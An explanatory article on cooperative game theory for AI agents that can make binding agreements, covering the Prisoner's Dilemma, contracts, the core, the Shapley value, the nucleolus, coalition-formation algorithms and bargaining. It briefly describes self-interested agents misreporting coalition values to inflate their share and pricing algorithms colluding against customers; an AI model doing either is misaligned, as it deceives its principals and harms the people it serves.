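# Cooperative game theory as a model of AI agents that can make enforceable agreements

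## What it means for an agreement to be enforceable

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each party depends on the choices of all the parties. Cooperative game theorists assume that the parties can make enforceable agreements, and study which groups will form and how the members of a group will share what they gain together. Non-cooperative game theorists study each party's separate choices, and have to include any power the parties have to commit themselves as a move in the game.

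An agreement is enforceable, or binding, if the parties cannot break it once they have made it, or if something outside their later choices keeps them from gaining by breaking it. A self-enforcing agreement has no such support, and the parties keep it only because each prefers to as long as the others do.

The parties here are AI agents, programs that pursue goals over many steps and deal with other programs that have different goals or owners. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, expect such dealings to become more common as AI systems control more of the world. They cite an early case, the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major role. The ability to bind themselves to a deal can reverse what game theory predicts AI agents will do, as a two-agent example shows.

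### A dilemma between two agents

Suppose that two AI agents work for different companies and that each holds data the other could use. Each must decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to send its data. An agent's payoff measures how well the result serves whatever the agent pursues. If neither sends, each gets a payoff of 1. Sending lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 2. Game theorists call sending cooperation and withholding defection. In each cell below, agent 1's payoff comes first.

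| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the mathematician Albert Tucker invented in the spring of 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Agent 1 therefore does better by defecting whatever agent 2 does, which makes defection a dominant strategy. The same holds for agent 2.

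Both agents defect, which is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose among their strategies at random. But an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. An outcome is efficient if no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient because both agents would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated.

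Now suppose the agents talk first and each promises to send its data. The promises change none of the payoffs. An agent that believes the other's promise gains 1 by breaking its own, and an agent that doubts the other's promise also does better by defecting, so the agreement is not self-enforcing. In the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, John Harsanyi said that without enforceable agreements, the ability to communicate is of no real help toward a cooperative outcome. This is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in every game. Two agents that only need to pick the same communication channel can settle the matter by talking, because neither gains by departing from what they agreed.

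Repetition can make the promise self-enforcing. Suppose that the agents face the same choice every week with no known final week, and that each values a payoff one week away at a fraction γ of the same payoff today. Each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, a strategy known as grim trigger. An agent that defects first gains 1 now (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later week (1 instead of 2). The later losses are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). They are at least as large as the gain when γ is at least one half, so sufficiently patient agents keep the promise without outside enforcement.

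Conitzer and Oesterheld warn against relying on repeated interaction to sustain cooperation. Some interactions, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Repeated games also have a vast number of equilibria, and in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection is still one of them. They cite experiments on a model of agents in a social network, where gradually changing the parameters took the largest group that could sustain cooperation from everyone to no one.

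### The same dilemma with a contract

In the single encounter, an enforceable contract could require an agent that defects to pay the other agent 2. If both defect, the two payments cancel.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each agent now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation is the dominant strategy. Any penalty *t* above 1 would have the same effect. If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3 − *t* by defecting. If the other defects, it gets *t* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Because both agents cooperate, neither pays the penalty.

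An agent risks nothing by signing a contract that takes effect only once both agents have signed. Its payoff rises from 1 to 2 if the other agent signs too, and stays at 1 otherwise. A one-sided pledge is riskier. If only agent 1 is penalized for defecting, agent 1 will cooperate, agent 2 will defect, and agent 1 will get 0 instead of the 1 it would get without a contract. Each agent therefore needs a conditional commitment, which is a binding commitment that depends on what the other agent has committed to.

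The arrangement works only if the penalty can actually be collected. An agent that has just defected would rather keep the 2 than hand it over, so unless something makes it pay, its promise to pay is no more reliable than its earlier promise to cooperate. Somebody or something must be able to find out who defected, which here includes telling a usable dataset from a worthless file, and to take something the defector holds. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) has the two parties reach an agreement "that should be assumed to be enforceable" and does not try to explain how it is enforced.

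### The dilemma as a cooperative game

In cooperative game theory, a coalition is a group of agents that acts together under an enforceable agreement, and a single agent counts as a coalition of one. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total payoff its members can secure by their own joint action. Three values describe the two agents with data to exchange: v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1 and v(1,2) = 4.

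These numbers come from a conversion that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of cooperative game theory, pioneered in the 1940s. Ray (2007) explains in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation* that the conversion credits each coalition with what its members can guarantee themselves no matter what outsiders do. An agent acting alone can guarantee 1 by defecting, whereas cooperating might leave it with 0. Together, the two agents can get a total of 4, 3 or 2, so they choose 4. Ray criticises the conversion because outsiders often have no reason to cause as much harm as they can. This criticism does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is both the most harmful thing the other agent can do and the best thing it can do for itself.

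Summarizing what the pair can achieve as the single number 4 requires a further assumption, transferable utility, meaning that agents can pass payoff to one another one for one, as with money that both value linearly. A side payment is such a transfer made as part of an agreement. With side payments, the agents can divide the 4 as they like. For example, they can take 2 each, or agent 2 can pay 1 to agent 1, which leaves agent 1 with 3 and agent 2 with 1. Without side payments, they can only choose one of the four cells of the original table or randomize among them. They could still give agent 2 an average of 1 by tossing a fair coin between mutual cooperation and a lone defection by agent 1, but agent 1 would then average 2.5 instead of the 3 it gets with the side payment.

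Side payments also change which outcomes are efficient. In the original game, the outcome where only one agent defects, with payoffs of 3 and 0, is efficient because every other outcome gives the defector less. Once the agents can pay each other, that outcome is no longer efficient, because both would do better by cooperating and dividing the total payoff as 3.5 and 0.5.

Nash considered the assumption of transferable utility unnecessarily restrictive. He argued that if players can pay one another, the analyst can include the payments among the moves of the game. His caution is sensible for AI agents. Two trading agents that both try to earn money for their owners come close to having transferable utility. But an agent whose only goal is to finish a task on time may have no use for a payment, and then the sum of its utility and its partner's means little.

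The three numbers contain far less information than the table did. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, describes how this information is lost in steps. The fullest description of a strategic situation is a game tree, which specifies who moves when and what each player knows at that point. The strategic form, used in the tables above, keeps the strategies but omits the timing. The characteristic function (v) omits the strategies too. Serrano calls the resulting coalition a "black box" because the theorist knows what its members can obtain together but not how they obtain it.

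If the lone defector's payoff in the example rises from 3 to 3.9 and nothing else changes, the coalition values are still 1, 1 and 4. But the penalty in the contract must now exceed 1.9 to make cooperation dominant, and grim trigger works only if γ is at least about 0.66. The same three values would also fit two agents that can earn 4 on a joint project in which neither has any opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell from v alone how strong an enforcer a pair needs, or whether it needs one at all.

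Serrano considers the abstraction an advantage because conclusions drawn from the characteristic function v do not depend on unimportant procedural details. This is a good defence when enforcement is secure, but when it is in doubt, how much an agent could gain by defecting is an important detail that v leaves out.

### Whether enforcement belongs in the definition

Many theorists define cooperative game theory by its assumption that agreements can be enforced. Harsanyi, in the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, described cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, and credited Nash with distinguishing them from non-cooperative games. Ray likewise separates cooperative from non-cooperative theory by the assumption that players can write binding agreements without worrying about how anyone will enforce them.

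Serrano objects to defining cooperative game theory by the presence of an outside enforcer, for two reasons. First, enforcement concerns how to put a division into effect, while cooperative theory only identifies or recommends payoffs. Second, non-cooperative theory also needs an enforcer. When both prisoners in Tucker's story defect, someone has to impose the resulting outcome. More broadly, Serrano notes, standard economics presumes a legal system that protects property and upholds contracts. Serrano would define cooperative theory as one that takes coalitions, and the payoffs feasible for each coalition, as given.

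The objection is right that no enforcer appears in v, but applying v to actual agents still assumes enforcement. Someone who writes v(1,2) = 4 for two AI agents assumes that the pair can carry out mutual cooperation, and in a single encounter they can do so only if something holds them to it. Otherwise they will end with a total of 2, and a theory of how they divide 4 will not describe them. The comparison with non-cooperative theory also leaves out a difference of degree, since it takes more enforcement to make players honour whatever deal they strike than to make the rules of a game hold.

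Ray writes of agreements in the cooperative tradition, "Just how it is binding is not really up for discussion." Repeated play, social sanctions or the law might hold the parties to their word, but the theorist leaves that question to others. Economists who study firms and governments can often do the same because contract law already exists. For AI agents the answer is less settled. Candidates include courts that act against an agent's owner, payments locked up in advance, and programs that can read each other's code, but each covers only some deals.

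### Cooperative theory, cooperative behaviour and cooperative AI

Cooperative behaviour, such as sending the data in the example above, can arise without a binding agreement. It does so between patient agents that follow grim trigger, and non-cooperative theorists have studied it at length. In cooperative game theory, players may be entirely selfish, and a coalition may exist to exploit outsiders, as a price-fixing cartel does. Serrano points out that some of the divisions in the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving, are hard to describe as fair. Some authors prefer the name "coalitional" game theory because "cooperative" can wrongly suggest that the theory is about cooperative behaviour in general, or that it assumes players are kind or fair.

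Research on cooperative AI aims to design AI systems that can reach good joint outcomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld state in a footnote that their agenda for the field will rely mainly on non-cooperative game theory, though cooperative game theory may also play a role. They acknowledge that this terminology is confusing. Most of the routes to cooperation they examine do not rely on an outside enforcer. The routes include repeated interaction, agents that take turns verifiably giving up some of their own options, agents that face copies of themselves, and agents that can read one another's source code. They do not treat cooperation among AI systems as always desirable, because pricing algorithms that cooperate with one another may be colluding against customers.

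Conitzer and Oesterheld's opening example shows why the field exists and what enforcement could add. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The quality of the service is the lower of the two levels. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if both chose the same level. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does better by dropping to 5, and each keeps gaining by undercutting the other until both reach 0. This is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets 2, although both care mostly about quality. Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent almost perfectly with human aims does not guarantee a good result from the agents together.

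Suppose the two agents have an enforceable contract under which the one that chose the lower level pays 2 to the other. Each agent's payoff then equals the quality of the service plus 2 in every case, so neither gains by undercutting. In coalitional terms, each agent can secure 2 alone and the pair can secure 18. Conitzer and Oesterheld ask how agents might get from the bad equilibrium to the good outcome without such a contract, whereas cooperative theorists assume the contract and ask what share of the 18 each agent gets.

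### The Nash program

In the 1951 paper, Nash proposed to connect the two branches by modeling the negotiation that precedes a cooperative game as part of a larger non-cooperative game, in which offers, demands and replies are moves. The equilibria of the larger game then give the solution to the cooperative one. Game theorists call this project the Nash program. Researchers usually start from a cooperative solution, a rule such as the core or the Shapley value that selects one or more divisions for each cooperative game. They then look for a bargaining procedure whose equilibria yield the same divisions.

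Two agents with data to exchange get 1 each without a deal and 4 in total with one, so they have a surplus of 2 to divide. In a procedure that the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, agent 1 proposes a division, and agent 2 either accepts it or makes a counterproposal, which agent 1 can accept or counter in turn. Suppose that after each refusal the talks continue with probability δ and otherwise collapse, leaving each agent with 1. A responder will accept a share *x* of the surplus if it is at least as good as refusing and becoming the proposer with probability δ. The proposer offers no more than it must, so *x* = δ(1 − *x*), which gives the responder δ/(1 + δ) of the surplus and the proposer 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the agents agree at once, on payoffs of about 2.05 for the proposer and 1.95 for the responder. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of proposing first vanishes and each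 agent's payoff approaches 2.

That limit is the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over what they would have without a deal. Nash reached the same division through a quite different procedure. In his 1953 game, both agents state their demands simultaneously, and each receives its demand if the two are compatible. This game alone doesn't single out one division, because any pair of demands that exactly uses up the total is an equilibrium. Nash therefore added a little uncertainty about how much there was to divide. As that uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium approaches the Nash bargaining solution. Since two such different procedures lead to the same division, there is some reason to expect it in negotiations that match neither of them exactly.

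The program's practitioners acknowledge its limits. Eric van Damme, another speaker in the seminar of Kuhn and colleagues, observed that it gives a definite answer only if the bargaining game has a single solution, and that the model must resemble real negotiation while staying simple enough to solve. Serrano adds that success can be trivial, because a theorist can always write down a game in which the players receive a chosen division if they all agree to it and something bad if they do not. Since this works for any division, we learn nothing about the one chosen. A result is informative only if bargainers might plausibly use the procedure.

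None of these games explains why a deal holds once the parties have made it. When agent 2 accepts an offer in Rubinstein's procedure, the game ends and the division takes effect, so neither agent can go back on it later. Nash wrote in his 1953 paper, in a passage Serrano quotes, that "we need a sort of umpire who will enforce contracts or commitments". Two AI agents that trade offers over a message channel are therefore playing Rubinstein's game only if something enforces the accepted offer. Otherwise they have exchanged promises about how to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if they play it once, both will defect.

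## Which coalitions hold together: the core and the Shapley value

If two agents fail to make a deal, each has to act alone. Among three agents, any two can make a deal without the third, so an agent's share of a joint payoff also depends on what it could earn in smaller groups. Cooperative game theorists have two main ways to work out the shares. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. The Shapley value is a single division that gives each agent the average amount it adds when the agents join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. The Shapley value can lie outside the core, and in some games the core is empty.

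### The characteristic function

Suppose three AI agents with different owners can pool their resources. Agent A has data, agent B has computing power and agent C has specialist skills. None of them can earn anything alone.

| Coalition | Any one agent | A and B | A and C | B and C | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A list like this, with a value v(S) for every possible coalition S, is called a characteristic function. A group of n agents has 2ⁿ − 1 possible coalitions, because each agent is either in or out and the empty group does not count, so three agents can form seven. The largest coalition, which contains all the agents, is the grand coalition. Using one number per coalition requires transferable utility, and it also requires that a coalition's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do.

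This characteristic function is superadditive, meaning that two coalitions with no members in common never lose by merging: v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T). Theorists often assume superadditivity because the members of a merged group could always act as they did before. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues explain in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* why it can fail for software agents. Larger groups spend more on communication, their joint planning problem may be harder than the separate ones, they may run out of time to coordinate, and they may face antitrust penalties. In the example, the grand coalition earns the most, so the only question left is whether the agents can agree on how to share the 100.

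### The core

A division of the grand coalition's full value is in the core if the members of every smaller coalition S together get at least v(S). An equal split fails this test because it gives A and B a total of 66.7, and they could earn 80 without C.

Since A and B need at least 80 of the 100, C can get at most 20. Similarly, B can get at most 40, because A and C could earn 60, and A can get at most 60, because B and C could earn 40. Any division of the 100 within these three limits is in the core, such as 50 for A, 35 for B and 15 for C. The core is a triangle with corners at (60, 40, 0), (60, 20, 20) and (40, 40, 20).

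The core therefore only narrows A's payoff to between 40 and 60. With only two agents, it is even less informative, because it contains every efficient division that gives each agent at least what it could get alone. Predicting a single division requires a theory of bargaining.

A coalition's threat to leave may not be credible if a smaller group inside it would then break away in turn. Ray proves in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* that ignoring all such threats leaves the same divisions in the core. The proof does not cover the case in which an outsider lures away one of the coalition's members, which matters a great deal when the core is empty.

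The core can also leave some agents with nothing. Suppose that 1,001 agents each hold a dataset, that 1,000 agents each have the computing power to exploit one dataset, and that every matched pair earns 1. In the core, each computing agent gets 1 and each data agent gets nothing, because there is always a spare data agent willing to work for slightly less. This is a version of an old example about left and right gloves, which Ray also discusses. AI agents are easy to copy, and the example implies that one copy too many could wipe out the earnings of every agent of that kind. But the data agents could avoid this by first signing a binding pact not to undercut one another. A coalition of data agents has a value of 0 in the characteristic function, so the core doesn't reflect the bargaining power the pact would give them.

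### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953. If the agents join the grand coalition one at a time, each can be credited with the amount by which the coalition's value rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of these credits over all possible joining orders, of which there are six for three agents.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
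| A, B, C | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average** | **43.3** | **33.3** | **23.3** |

For n agents, the formula for agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The second bracket is what agent i adds to S. The first is the fraction of joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

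Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the grand coalition.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same agents take part in two games, an agent's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two separate games.

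None of the axioms requires that agents want to stay. In the example, A and B together receive 76.7 but could take 80 by leaving, so the Shapley value lies outside the core. C adds only 20 to what A and B can earn without it, but it receives 23.3 because the average also counts the 60 it adds when it joins A alone and the 40 it adds when it joins B alone. If A and B are free to sign their own contract, they have no reason to give C a share for what it would have added if one of them had been absent.

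The two solutions do not conflict if every agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to any smaller one inside it. Such games are called convex, and their Shapley value is always in the core. The example would be convex if the three agents could earn 140 together, but 105 is enough to bring the Shapley value into the core. A, B and C would then get 45, 35 and 25, which gives A and B together exactly the 80 they could earn as a pair.

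### When no division is stable

Suppose that the three agents can earn only 85 together, perhaps because three-way coordination is costly, and that the other values stay the same. The function is still superadditive, and the grand coalition still earns more than any other arrangement. But to stay in it, A and B need at least 80 between them, A and C need 60, and B and C need 40. These minimums add up to 180. That sum counts each payoff twice, because each agent belongs to two pairs, so the three payoffs must total at least 90. The agents have only 85 to share, so the core is empty.

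Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently turned this reasoning into a general test in the 1960s. The test assigns each coalition smaller than the grand coalition a weight between 0 and 1, so that for every agent, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if, for every such set of weights, the grand coalition's value is at least the weighted sum of the smaller coalitions' values. In the example, a weight of one half on each pair gives ½ × (80 + 60 + 40) = 90, which exceeds the grand coalition's value of 85, so the core is empty. For three agents in a superadditive game, this is the only set of weights that needs checking. With more agents, there are infinitely many sets of weights, but Ray explains that checking a finite number of them is always enough.

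We can think of the weights as shares of time. If each agent spent half its time with each of its two possible partners, and half the time produced half the value, the three pairs would earn 90 in total. The three agents could then do this under a single contract, so the grand coalition would be worth at least 90. The core can therefore be empty only if something prevents the agents from dividing their effort this way, such as a project that needs an agent's full attention or an exclusive licence. An AI agent that can run several copies of itself faces fewer such obstacles than a human partner, although its computing budget may still force it to choose between partners.

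Majority rule is a different kind of obstacle. If three agents share a budget of 1 and any two of them can decide how to spend it, each pair is worth 1, and so is the grand coalition. A division is in the core only if every pair receives at least 1. Each agent belongs to two pairs, so this would take a total of at least 1.5, which exceeds the budget, and the core is empty.

### What an empty core means when contracts bind

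Without lasting contracts, an empty core can lead to endless switching. Suppose the three agents with 85 to share begin with 45 for A, 25 for B and 15 for C. A and B can leave and earn 80 together, with 50 for A and 30 for B. C, left with nothing, can offer A 55 of the 60 they could earn together and keep 5. B, now alone, then offers C 10 of the 40 they could earn together and keeps 30. That leaves A with nothing, so A wins B back by offering 35 of the 80. The switching can continue because, when the core is empty, some group can always gain by leaving the current arrangement.

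Economists debated a case like this in 1981. Ronald Coase had argued that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the arrangement with the highest total profit. Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen replied with an example of two polluting factories and a laundry. Each pair of firms could raise its joint profits by $4,000, and all three could raise theirs by $5,000. Half the sum of the pairs' gains is $6,000, which is more than the $5,000 all three could gain together, so the core is empty. Aivazian and Callen predicted that the firms would renegotiate endlessly.

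In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted their arithmetic but objected that such contracts would be very peculiar, because any party could break them at will. Real contracts usually run for a set time and carry penalties. If a factory that reopened had to pay the laundry $10,000 per period, and the laundry had to pay $20,000 to any firm it excluded from a new deal, nobody would gain by leaving. The firms would also have good reason to accept such clauses. Coase calculated that they would average about $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333 if the pairs kept replacing one another, and that each could get more from a lasting three-way contract.

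The same remedy works for the three AI agents. Suppose they sign a contract that gives A 40, B 27 and C 18, and that requires any agent that leaves to form a pair to pay 20 to the agent left behind. A and B could still earn 80 as a pair, but after each paid C 20 they would keep 40 between them, less than the 67 they get under the contract. An empty core means that, before anyone signs, for every proposal some group can do better, but it does not make a signed contract unstable when contracts bind. The result depends on who signs first and on whether the parties can later replace the contract.

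Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements II*, analyses what happens if they cannot, using a version of Rubinstein's bargaining procedure in which the proposer also chooses the coalition. If every member accepts, the coalition leaves the negotiation for good. Otherwise, the first to refuse makes the next proposal after a short delay. Ray considers equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends only on the current offer and on which agents are still available. If the agents are very patient and all three could earn 85 together, the outcome depends on who proposes first. If A or B does, the two of them sign for about 40 each and C gets nothing. If C does, it signs with A, and A gets about 40, C about 20 and B nothing. The total is therefore 80 or 60, less than the 85 available.

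The waste arises because a proposer has to pay each partner about as much as the partner could get by refusing and making the next proposal. C would want about 20 but adds only 5 to what A and B can earn. Ray proves that when the core is empty and agents are patient enough, this kind of bargaining is inefficient no matter who goes first. It can also be inefficient when the core is non-empty. If the three agents could earn 100 together, C would still propose a contract among all three, but A or B would still sign only with the other, because C adds 20 and would demand slightly more. All three are certain to sign, whoever goes first, only if no smaller coalition earns more per member than the grand coalition. A and B average 40 each, so the three agents would have to earn at least 120 together.

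These results suggest that agents able to bind themselves will not always capture all the available gains, but the results depend on agents being unable to reopen a contract. In *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, Hyndman and Ray (2007) prove that agents who can replace a contract with the consent of everyone who signed it eventually reach an efficient outcome, provided that coalitions do not affect outsiders. *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (1998) has a similar result, that renegotiation always leads to the grand coalition if agents can keep bargaining after they carry out an agreement.

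In the example, A and B could sign for 40 each and then invite C to join, which would raise the total from 80 to 85. They risk nothing by negotiating with C, because their own contract stands if the talks fail. The order of signing still affects how much each agent gets. C can hope only for part of the extra 5 if it joins last, whereas B could claim much more by joining after A and C, because it would add 25. The agents also lose some payoff while the smaller contract is in force, though AI agents that can redraft a contract within seconds would lose little.

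Experiments with people suggest that the core matters in practice. *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem* (Aivazian, Callen and McCracken, 2009) compared bargaining in games with and without a core. When the core was empty and property rights were unclear, participants reached more inefficient agreements and went through more rounds of switching.

### The nucleolus

Another response to an empty core is to look for the division that is closest to stable. For any division, a coalition's complaint is the total amount its members could gain by leaving. In 1969, David Schmeidler proposed making the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. The resulting division is called the nucleolus. There is exactly one nucleolus whenever the grand coalition is worth at least as much as its members are worth separately, and it lies in the core if the core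 is not empty.

With 85 to share, the nucleolus gives A 48.3, B 28.3 and C 8.3. Each pair could then gain 3.3 by leaving, and any other division would let at least one pair gain more. If the agents' contract makes a pair that leaves pay a fee of at least 3.3, the nucleolus division is stable. No smaller fee could stabilise any division of the 85. An enforcer that can collect only small penalties could therefore hold this coalition together if the agents choose the division carefully. The earlier contract's penalty of 20 per agent was far more than they needed.

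The nucleolus satisfies the efficiency, symmetry and null-player axioms, so Shapley needed a fourth axiom, additivity, to single out his own value. As a prediction, the nucleolus has the same weakness as the Shapley value, because its definition doesn't explain why self-interested agents would arrive at the division that minimises complaints rather than one that favours whoever made the first offer.

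### The cost of computing coalitions

Each additional agent doubles the number of possible coalitions. Ten agents have 1,023 coalitions, and 30 agents have about 1.07 billion. Confirming that a division is in the core may require comparing it with the value of every coalition, and the Shapley formula uses all of these values too. A computer that is a million times faster can therefore handle only about 20 more agents. For the Shapley value, averaging over a random sample of joining orders gives a reasonable estimate.

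If the game is not superadditive, the agents must also work out how to split into groups. Multi-agent systems researchers call a division of all the agents into groups a coalition structure. Three agents can form five coalition structures, ten can form 115,975, and 30 can form about 8.5 × 10²³. Since the 1990s, much of the research on coalition formation has aimed to find the structure with the highest total value without examining them all.

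In 1998, Sandholm and colleagues established how much an algorithm must search to guarantee any fraction of the highest possible total. It must see every coalition in at least one structure, because an unseen coalition might be worth more than all the others. For n agents, this takes at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ structures, or about 537 million for 30 agents. Even then, the guarantee is only that the best structure found has at least one thirtieth of the highest possible total. Sandholm and colleagues designed an algorithm that reaches this guarantee with the least possible search and steadily improves it given more time.

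Later algorithms are much faster in practice. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (2014) reports finding the best structure for 27 agents in 0.175% of the time the fastest earlier method needed. But the number of possible coalitions still doubles with each added agent, and *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit for exact methods at around 30 agents. Its program, SALDAE, starts from one structure and repeatedly splits or merges coalitions, concentrating on the most valuable structures found so far. It can handle thousands of agents but cannot guarantee the best answer.

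Agents can also share the work of calculating coalitions' values. Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, trace this idea to Onn Shehory and Sarit Kraus, who in the mid-1990s had agents negotiate over which values each would calculate. That method needed many messages and could leave several agents calculating the same value. If each of 30 agents calculated the value of every coalition it belonged to, they would do about 16 billion calculations, 15 times as many as necessary. With Payne and Riley's method, each agent can work out which values to calculate from its identification number and the total number of agents, without sending any messages.

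Payne and Riley's method also assigns the calculation of each coalition's value to one of its own members, because self-interested agents may lie about coalitions they do not belong to. In the example with 100 to share, suppose that the agents have agreed to divide by the Shapley value and that C calculates v(AB). If C reports 60 instead of 80, its own share rises from 23.3 to 30. Under Payne and Riley's rule, A or B would calculate v(AB) instead. C could still exaggerate the value of its coalition with A, however, and they acknowledge that some risk of misreporting remains. Misreported values can therefore distort the shares even when the contract to divide by a formula is binding.

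The core is a weaker prediction for large groups of agents, because it relies on any coalition with a better option finding it. This is reasonable for three agents, but several hundred can form so many coalitions that nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them. A division outside the core may then last simply because no group discovers that it could do better. Some games have a structure that makes the search easier. In a weighted voting game, a coalition wins if its members have enough votes between them, so each agent's votes and the winning threshold determine every coalition's value, and computers can find the core quickly.

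In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six language-model agents form groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents were based on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3. In each round an agent could stay in its group or move to another, and the process ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. When the researchers simply asked the agents which group they preferred, 41.8% of the trials ended in a stable arrangement. The figure was 58.4% when the agents reasoned step by step, and 73.2% when the researchers also told them to compare skills, coordination costs and their expected share.

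The experiment is weaker evidence about profitable coalitions than these figures suggest. Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so agents that consistently preferred a worse group counted as stable. Their formula for a group's value subtracts a coordination cost that rises steeply with size, and members split the rest equally. With the skill scores they report, each agent would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and at most 0.19 in any pair, so agents that maximised this payoff would never have joined a group. The models date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones. The agents also had no contracts and could not negotiate their shares, so the experiment does not test the core or the Shapley value.

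### Predicting agreements and assigning credit

Most recent work that applies cooperative game theory to language models uses the Shapley value to assign credit rather than to make predictions. When several models succeed or fail at a task as a team, a developer who wants to train them needs to know how much each one contributed. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) treats each agent as a player and measures how much better the system performs when that agent is present. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also takes the Shapley value as the standard starting point for dividing credit.

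*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a training method that bases each agent's reward partly on its Shapley value. Across four benchmarks that involve searching for information and reasoning about it, SHARP outperformed single-agent systems by 23.66% on average and other multi-agent systems by 14.05%. These gains are evidence that the Shapley value is a useful training signal, but they don't show what independent agents would agree to, because the agents in such a system belong to one developer and cannot leave. As Guo and colleagues point out, this line of work takes the grand coalition as fixed. The developer therefore doesn't need the division of rewards to lie in the core.

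It does matter if the agents have different owners. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to redistribute rewards among self-interested language-model agents, so that each has a reason to help the group, and illustrates the idea with two agents. With two, the Shapley value gives each agent what it could earn alone plus half of the surplus from cooperating, and this split is always in the core if the game is superadditive. With three or more, the Shapley value can fall outside the core. If a marketplace for AI agents paid A, B and C their Shapley values of 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3, A and B could leave and earn 3.3 more between them. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to bind all three to the formula before A and B could sign with each other.

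## How two agents divide the gains, and what threats do to the division

The core does not single out one division between two agents, so theorists have to add either conditions that a reasonable division should meet or a model of how the agents bargain. Most of their solutions depend on what each agent would get if the talks failed. Agents that can bind themselves to threats as firmly as to promises can change those payoffs, and they can gain by doing so even if nobody carries out a threat.

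### The Nash bargaining solution

Suppose two AI agents can rent 10 hours of computing time if they pool their budgets. Without a deal, agent 1 can afford 2 hours and agent 2 can afford none. Each agent's payoff is the number of hours it gets. The disagreement point, meaning the agents' payoffs if they reach no agreement, is therefore (2, 0).

Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), treated the bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He described their situation by the disagreement point and the set of payoff pairs they could reach together, including by randomising. He then looked for a rule that picks one pair from every such set and meets four conditions:

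- Efficiency: the rule always picks an efficient outcome.
- Symmetry: if the two agents are in identical positions, they get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: the outcome does not change if an agent's payoffs are measured in different units or from a different zero.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the agents would not have chosen does not change what they choose.

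Only the Nash bargaining solution meets all four. It picks the payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximise

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement payoffs and neither agent may get less than its own.

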